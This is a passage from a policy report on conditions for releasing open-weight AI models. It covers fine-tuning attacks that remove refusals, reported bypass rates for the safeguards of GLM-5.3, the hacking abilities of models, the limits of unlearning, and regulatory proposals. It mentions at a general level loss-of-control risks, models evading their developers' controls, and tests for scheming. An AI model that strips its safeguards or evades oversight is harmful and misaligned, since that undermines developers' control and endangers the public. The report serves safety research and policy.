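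Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released a few weeks later, went further. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that the model could build working exploits from start to finish on its own. They also got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

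The published tests provide less evidence about biology. Thinking Machines fine-tuned its open model Inkling to stop refusing and found that it gave no help with biological or chemical weapons beyond what existing open models already offered. This result doesn't show how much help those models give. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. The best open models have therefore probably passed ChatGPT Agent's level in biology, unless their developers limited that ability.

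### Attempts to take hacking skill out

No one appears to have published an experiment that filters or unlearns cybersecurity knowledge and then tests the model on real hacking tasks. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM's cybersecurity module on academic papers and judged its removal by how well the model then predicted text. Unlearning studies mostly use WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions.

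Those questions are a poor guide to hacking. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), people read 128 of them and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions. The model in that study began with a score of 58%. If a perfect method reduced it to guessing on the 108 hazardous questions and left the other 20 alone, the score would be

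(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30.

A method that pushes the score down to 25% has therefore probably removed some ordinary computing knowledge, although the lower number looks like a better result. *AGT^AO* (2026) reports that one existing unlearning method lowered a model's score in college computer science from 50 to 15. The study's own method kept the score at 51, but it too was judged by written answers and quiz scores. Those tests could miss remaining hacking skill, because a model that can no longer name an attack could still find the flaw by reading the code.

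The closest thing to a real test comes from a closed model, Claude Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities during training. The Decoder reports a big improvement in coding, while the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads Anthropic's own tests as showing about the same hacking ability as the previous version. This is encouraging, but without a normally trained version for comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much the effort achieved. The results also don't show what would happen if an attacker had the weights. The next version, Opus 4.8, was somewhat better at hacking than Opus 4.7 when Anthropic tested it without safeguards.

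Whether hacking can be separated from general skill depends partly on how models learn it, and accounts differ. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic did not train Mythos, its first model able to build sophisticated exploits alone, on security tasks, and that the ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that Anthropic did train it seriously on hacking. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls that model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities.

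The scores in the model card suggest that ordinary coding skill doesn't fully determine hacking skill:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 59.9 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
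| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in 6 hours, out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 |

Kimi K3 matches or beats GLM-5.3 on the three general tests but trails it by 22 points on ExploitBench. It also trails slightly on some of the card's other general tests, such as a difficult exam on which it scored 59.8 to GLM-5.3's 62.5. Z.ai had an interest in making its own model look good, but the joint British and American assessment gave Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 almost the same ExploitBench scores as Z.ai did.

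Security practice is one likely reason for the difference. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another, that Kimi K3 learned partly from other models' answers (distillation), which may teach coding better than it teaches exploitation. If either explanation is right, a developer could publish a strong coding model that is mediocre at building exploits.

The developer might not be able to keep it that way. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model, so the more than doubled ExploitBench score came entirely from later training, which anyone with the weights can continue. Z.ai doesn't say what that training cost, and it may have cost far more than most attackers could spend. But to attempt something similar, an attacker would need only vulnerable software and a program that checks whether each attack worked, not secret documents. The attempt on gpt-oss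 failed, but that model was too weak at long tasks to benefit. Repeating the experiment on Kimi K3 with a fixed budget would show how durable the separation is.

### Whether crossing one threshold predicts the others

A model that crosses the biology threshold is not necessarily close to crossing others, though supporters of a wider rule can argue that it probably is, because general ability drives every hazard domain. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology but considered it well below High in cybersecurity. The big jumps in hacking ability came about nine months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that some of the largest AISI has seen came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

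Hacking and general ability rise together over longer periods. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's hacking index, not much more than the four-month average lag in general ability. But almost all AI abilities improve with time, so two of them will be correlated across models from different years even if a model learns them separately, one from biology papers and the other from hacking practice.

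A fairer test would compare models of equal general ability. Let b, c and g be a model's scores in biology, cybersecurity and general ability, and let r be the correlation between two of them across many models. The correlation between biology and cybersecurity among models with the same general ability is then roughly the partial correlation

(r_bc − r_bg × r_cg) / √((1 − r_bg²)(1 − r_cg²)).

Suppose, for illustration, that biology and cybersecurity scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability and 0.81 with each other. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. Biology scores would predict hacking ability well on their own, but they would not improve the prediction for a regulator who already knew the model's general ability. A general benchmark would be a better trigger for extra checks, and it would still work if the developer had filtered biology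 out of the training data.

The real numbers can't be determined from the available evidence. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have similar coding ability but differ widely in one hazard domain, and AISI warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. Even a high correlation would mainly be a reason to test the other domains whenever a model crosses the threshold in one. The tests cost little compared with training the model, and they provide better evidence than a prediction from its biology score.

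### Working out what a filter removed

If reasoning can make up for missing knowledge, biology may also become harder to separate from general skill as models improve. Thinking Machines, which is hopeful about filtering, acknowledges that a capable model might re-derive what the developer filtered out. How much it could re-derive depends on what knowledge is missing. A model could reason from general biology that changes to a virus's surface protein may affect which cells the virus enters. It would find it much harder to work out which of thousands of possible changes has a particular effect, because biologists usually learn that by measuring it.

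A model can look up missing knowledge more easily than it can derive it. Access to a browser accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. In *Deep Ignorance*'s open-book test, small filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given the right passage. A stronger model could also find the passage itself, compare it with other papers and notice contradictions.

TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, partly separates the two. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols from their own laboratory work, including steps that are not available online. They introduced errors, described what went wrong and asked for the cause. A model can't simply look up the answers with a browser, yet gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models both before and after the malicious fine-tuning. At least some troubleshooting skill must therefore come from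 applying broader knowledge to a new case. But gpt-oss was trained on plenty of biology, so the test doesn't show whether a model trained on thoroughly filtered data could do the same.

Halving some of gpt-oss's biology data had no visible effect on its scores, perhaps because the remaining half contained most of the same facts. That explanation is simpler than supposing that reasoning filled the gaps. Wallace and colleagues think that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and that restoring the filtered documents might have made their attack stronger.

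To settle this, researchers would need a filtered and an unfiltered model, both large enough to reason well. They could test each with and without a browser, and with short and long reasoning times. If the performance gap between the models narrowed with longer reasoning, better reasoning would gradually erode the protection from filtering. Until then, a regulator can at least require developers to test filtered models with a browser and long reasoning times.

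### What is left when a domain can't be separated

If no one can durably remove hacking skill from a good programming model, a domain-specific requirement for cybersecurity effectively bans publishing any model above the threshold. The all-listed-domains form of the requirement would extend that ban to models like the one in the worked example, which had crossed only the biology threshold before the attack. A rule-maker must then choose between keeping the weights private, releasing them in stages and accepting the risk.

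The case for withholding dangerous capabilities is that attackers adapt faster than their targets. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI as saying the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Papadatos gives the example of a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week when a hospital can't. But defenders would lose these capabilities too. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models after the leading US models refused to help.

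Staged release suits hacking risks better than biological ones, because a software flaw is much less useful to attackers once users have installed a fix. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders access first, then letting vetted groups fine-tune a model on the developer's servers, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which is long enough to find many flaws but probably too short for hospitals and small companies to install the fixes. Early access also cannot uncover flaws in software written after the release.

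Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues for accepting the risk for now. It predicts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and that governments will then step in long before the internet becomes unusable. On this view, campaigning for a ban in advance makes sense only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late, as with an AI takeover. The argument's weakness is that a later ban can stop new releases but can't recall the weights that did the damage. Those weights would at least become less dangerous as defenders fixed the flaws these models could exploit.

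The essay is more tentative about biology. It predicts that AI will double the harm from an attack before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack would serve as a warning. But it notes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that the warning might never come. Accepting the risk is therefore easier to defend for hacking than for biology, and a rule could reasonably require a durable filter for biology and a staged release for hacking.

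Developers can also justify accepting risk by showing that a new model adds little to what existing open models can do. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines used it for Inkling. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, can take open models past a threshold without any single release seeming responsible. A rule for hacking would therefore also need a fixed limit on what a published model can do, whatever models are already available.

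## How developers and lawmakers scope release conditions

Thinking Machines published its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small under a standard with no fixed limit. It asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The company also explained how it reached the decision, so Inkling is a good starting point for comparing release conditions. The comparison requires four facts about each condition: what triggers it, which domains it covers, whether anyone tests the model after tampering, and whether the developer must remove a capability, build lasting safeguards or only assess the risk.

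### The Inkling release

Thinking Machines treats safety testing as a necessary part of releasing any model, so no capability threshold triggered the tests. Its staff tested whether the model would help with weapons and hacking, comply with other harmful requests, or misbehave when using software tools. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in text, images and audio, across 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

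The tampering test was narrower. The company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its weapons and hacking tests, but it reports no such test for self-harm or sabotage. In effect, it applied something like the all-listed-domains requirement to dangerous capabilities and tested the other safeguards only as released. This makes some sense, since a model trained to comply will fail a test of whether it refuses.

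Thinking Machines seems to have tested Inkling with a fairly mild attack. It describes only training the model to comply, whereas OpenAI's test of gpt-oss removed the model's refusals and also trained it in biology and hacking. Someone who gave Inkling more training in virology might get more harmful help from it.

The policy doesn't require the company to remove any knowledge. Thinking Machines still treats that as an open research question.

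Thinking Machines instead bases release on the comparison with other open models. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangerous abilities easier to use, because matching other open models in capability was not enough on its own. But the comparison can't determine what to do with a model that is clearly more dangerous than any other open one. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier, and plans a fuller framework with conditions for stopping a release.

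### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 24 letter organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Willison reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on open models. The letter defends openness but does not set out a release rule.

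The signatories argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, many researchers can find a model's weaknesses and develop and improve safeguards.

Anthropic replied three days later. It said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. It agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. But it disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It thought the opposite was at least as likely.

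The signatories have good support for their claim that openness helps people find weaknesses. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned from studying open weights how shallow refusals are. The claim about improving safeguards is weaker. When a developer improves a closed model, every user gets the new version, but someone who wants to misuse an open model can keep the old copy. Researchers have also been much better at breaking safeguards than at building ones that last.

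Whether openness favours defenders probably depends on the domain. Anthropic worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

Software is less one-sided because, as Thinking Machines notes, the same model could help defenders fix flaws first or help attackers exploit the many systems that nobody has updated. It cites the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, who fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, whereas vaccines have to be manufactured and injected. That difference is a reason to set release conditions by domain.

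Both sides have money at stake. Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing power to people who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Anthropic denies that it is trying to protect its business.

### What Anthropic would require

Anthropic wants governments to require safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. It thinks the results should determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk. It mentions modular training, the approach behind GRAM, as a promising method. It doesn't specify whether testers should fine-tune an open model before testing it.

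That gap matters most for alignment. Alignment tests measure propensities such as deception, and a good result for the released model is weak evidence about copies that other people have altered. But if models were tested after tampering, probably every open model would fail, because no known safeguard lasts.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) had set out more detailed obligations in June. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would assess four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. An independent evaluator would review the assessment. Under one option, an agency could fine a developer or block its further releases if the developer's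 models, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards active.

The obligations include no separate rule for open weights, and some fit them badly. "As deployed" could mean with refusals switched on, but an attacker would remove them. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to a model already in use, but nobody can do that once the weights are public. The framework would also require developers to report "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights. Open licences usually allow modification, so stripping a published model's refusals might not count as unauthorized.

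One provision does suit open models. It would require a developer to publish a new system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one of similar ability. An open release would seem to qualify because it has no monitoring or filters. The developer would have to document the risk but would not have to reduce it.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's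 controls.

"Imminent" is a poor test for open weights because the danger may depend on someone fine-tuning the model months after release, and by the time that risk is imminent, it is too late to block the release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes the broader criticism that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already is. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

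### What existing rules ask of open weights

The European Union comes closest to a tamper-resistance requirement. Its AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless it classifies them as posing systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor downloaded weights, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards built in before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model.

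Under the code's safety and security chapter, developers should also make safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, given how they plan to release the model. The code doesn't specify how much attack effort the safeguards must withstand, so the developer has to judge what is sufficient. The chapter lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation depends on how a model tends to behave, so a developer could not meet the standard for that risk by filtering out facts.

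American state laws require less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier federal draft whose duties largely mirror the state ones. It would require large developers to publish a framework covering their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, how they secure their weights and how they decide on deployment. Securing weights against theft matters little when the developer releases them publicly. A developer could commit in its framework to testing models after tampering, but nothing in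 these descriptions requires it to.

By contrast, the White House exempted open models from its pre-release review in August 2026. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the administration asked only the makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the review was voluntary and that the administration did not plan to publish its rules. The government would therefore test only models that their developers could still monitor and withdraw after release, excluding the open models that nobody could recall.

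### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version, which scaled a developer's duties to its size.
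- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent evaluators.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

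Neither this comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline mentions open weights or fine-tuning. Regulators could still require tamper resistance by writing it into the safety standards under the SAFE AI Act, or perhaps by making it a condition of approval under the MONITOR Act. They would have less opportunity to do so under the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding standards.

Timing matters more for open models than for closed ones. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues expect this power to take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months.

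An emergency order can work very well on a closed model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off worldwide. Such an order could stop a planned open release, but it could not switch off copies people had already downloaded. During those 18 months, the government might be able to block an open model in an emergency but still lack the routine tests it needs to decide when to do so.

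As described so far, none of these laws and bills sets a measurable tamper-resistance standard for open weights or settles whether such a standard should cover one hazard domain, several, or every safeguard in the model.

### Proposals for tiered release

Özcan and colleagues propose replacing the choice between open and closed with several levels of access. Most models could stay fully open. If a model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data. Other users could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't expose the weights. A model that would be unsafe at every level would not be released.

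They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, because developers now choose their own. They point out that Anthropic flagged a potentially high weapons risk in Claude Opus 4 in 2025, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks. They also want more research into tamper-resistant training and unlearning, but they don't specify what attack a model should survive. Sandboxes avoid the risk that a credentialed researcher leaks the weights, but they give researchers less freedom to modify the model.

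*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a hazard scale modelled on the levels that US agencies use for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Government experts would define the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the safeguards required at each level. The scale could easily include tamper resistance, by requiring models to withstand a larger attack budget at each higher level.

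Sophie's options for the United States start from biosecurity, but Sophie thinks they would apply to any form of misuse, including hacking. Most of them depend on a finding of unacceptable risk, which could come from standardised tests of dual-use ability. Ideally, Sophie wants safeguards for open models to become robust enough to make the restrictions unnecessary. A tamper-resistance test would be one way to tell when they are robust enough.

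| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Domains | Test after tampering | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Every release | Weapons, hacking and general misuse | Yes, for weapons and hacking | Assess added risk |
| Anthropic, July position | Sufficient capability | Cyber, biology and alignment | Not specified | Undergo testing |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | Weapons, cyber, loss of control and manipulation | Fine-tuning named, no budget set | Assess risk and build robust safeguards |
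| State laws | Training compute and developer size | Catastrophic risk | None described | Publish a framework and report incidents |
| White House review | State-of-the-art hacking in closed models | Cyber | None, as open models are exempt | Volunteer for testing |
| Three federal bills | Advanced models | No list described | None described | Undergo evaluation, with possible blocking |
| Özcan and colleagues | Defined safety thresholds | Set with domain experts | Not specified | Show safety or restrict access |

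### How a combined rule could read

A rule could combine parts of several of these proposals and treat domains differently where the evidence differs. The draft below, written for this report as an illustration, reuses the earlier notation for the attacker's budget (B), the worst-case score in a domain (W_d) and the domain's threshold (T_d). It adds an upper limit, U_d, for domains where a delay gives defenders time to prepare.

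1. The rule applies to any model above a set level of general ability whose developer plans to publish the weights.
2. Before publication, an independent tester attacks the model within budget B and records W_d for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The tester may remove refusals, train the model on specialist data, and give it a browser and long reasoning times.
3. In a domain that the regulator lists as separable, the developer may publish the weights only if W_d is below T_d. If the score is too high, the developer must remove the domain's knowledge and have the model tested again. Until it passes, the developer may offer access only through its own servers.
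4. In any other listed domain, a model that scores at or above T_d but below U_d must go through staged access. The regulator then decides whether the developer may publish the weights. A model at or above U_d stays on the developer's servers.
5. The developer must report how well refusals survive ordinary fine-tuning. No refusal has to survive a deliberate attack.
6. A filtered model must reach a minimum score on harmless subjects close to the removed domain.

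| Result after the attack | Separable domain | Other listed domain |
|---|---|---|
| Below T_d | Publish | Publish |
| From T_d up to U_d | Remove the knowledge and retest | Staged access, then review |
| U_d or above | Remove the knowledge and retest | Developer's servers only |

Under this rule, the hypothetical model from the earlier worked example could eventually become public. After the full attack, it scored 49 in biology, 27 in chemistry and 64 in cybersecurity. The threshold in each domain is 60, so the model passes in biology and chemistry but exceeds the limit in cybersecurity. If the upper limit for cybersecurity were 80, the developer would begin with staged access. The domain-specific requirement would instead allow immediate publication, while the all-listed-domains requirement would block release.

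The rule uses general ability to decide which models to test, so that a good biology filter doesn't exempt a model from the hacking test. The drawback is that every model above the general-ability threshold must be tested with three expensive attacks, even if it turns out to be harmless. The threshold in Clause 1 therefore has to be high enough to exclude small developers and universities.

Biology belongs in the separable group because much of the dangerous knowledge comes from particular documents, and because a few months of staged access would not give anyone time to prepare for a new virus. But no one has shown that a filter keeps a highly capable model below a biology threshold after a million-dollar attack. Clause 3 might therefore at first block every model that would exceed the threshold without a filter, though it would still reward developers for building better filters.

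Chemistry is harder to classify because Chen and colleagues filtered text on several kinds of weapons together, so their results don't show how separable chemistry is on its own. A regulator could begin by treating it like biology and revise the list after experiments that test chemistry separately.

For hacking, the difficult choices are the length of each stage and the upper limit. The stages could follow Thinking Machines' proposal, which also includes monitored public access before the weights are released. A fixed waiting period would be simple to enforce but, like Z.ai's two weeks, might be too short. The regulator could instead wait until the organisations most at risk had repaired the flaws the model found. Its review could also consider existing open models, so that a developer whose model adds little to what they can do could finish sooner. These comparisons should not change the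 upper limit.

Fraud and other misuse that depends on propensities fall outside the draft and would need separate rules.

The rule would also bind only developers within a government's jurisdiction. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights. The United States could require developers to pass the tests in clause 2 to get that protection, which would encourage them to take part but would not address dangerous models published in other countries. Anthropic accepts that testing has to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because doing so is in China's own interest. If so, an international version of the rule could start with biology alone.
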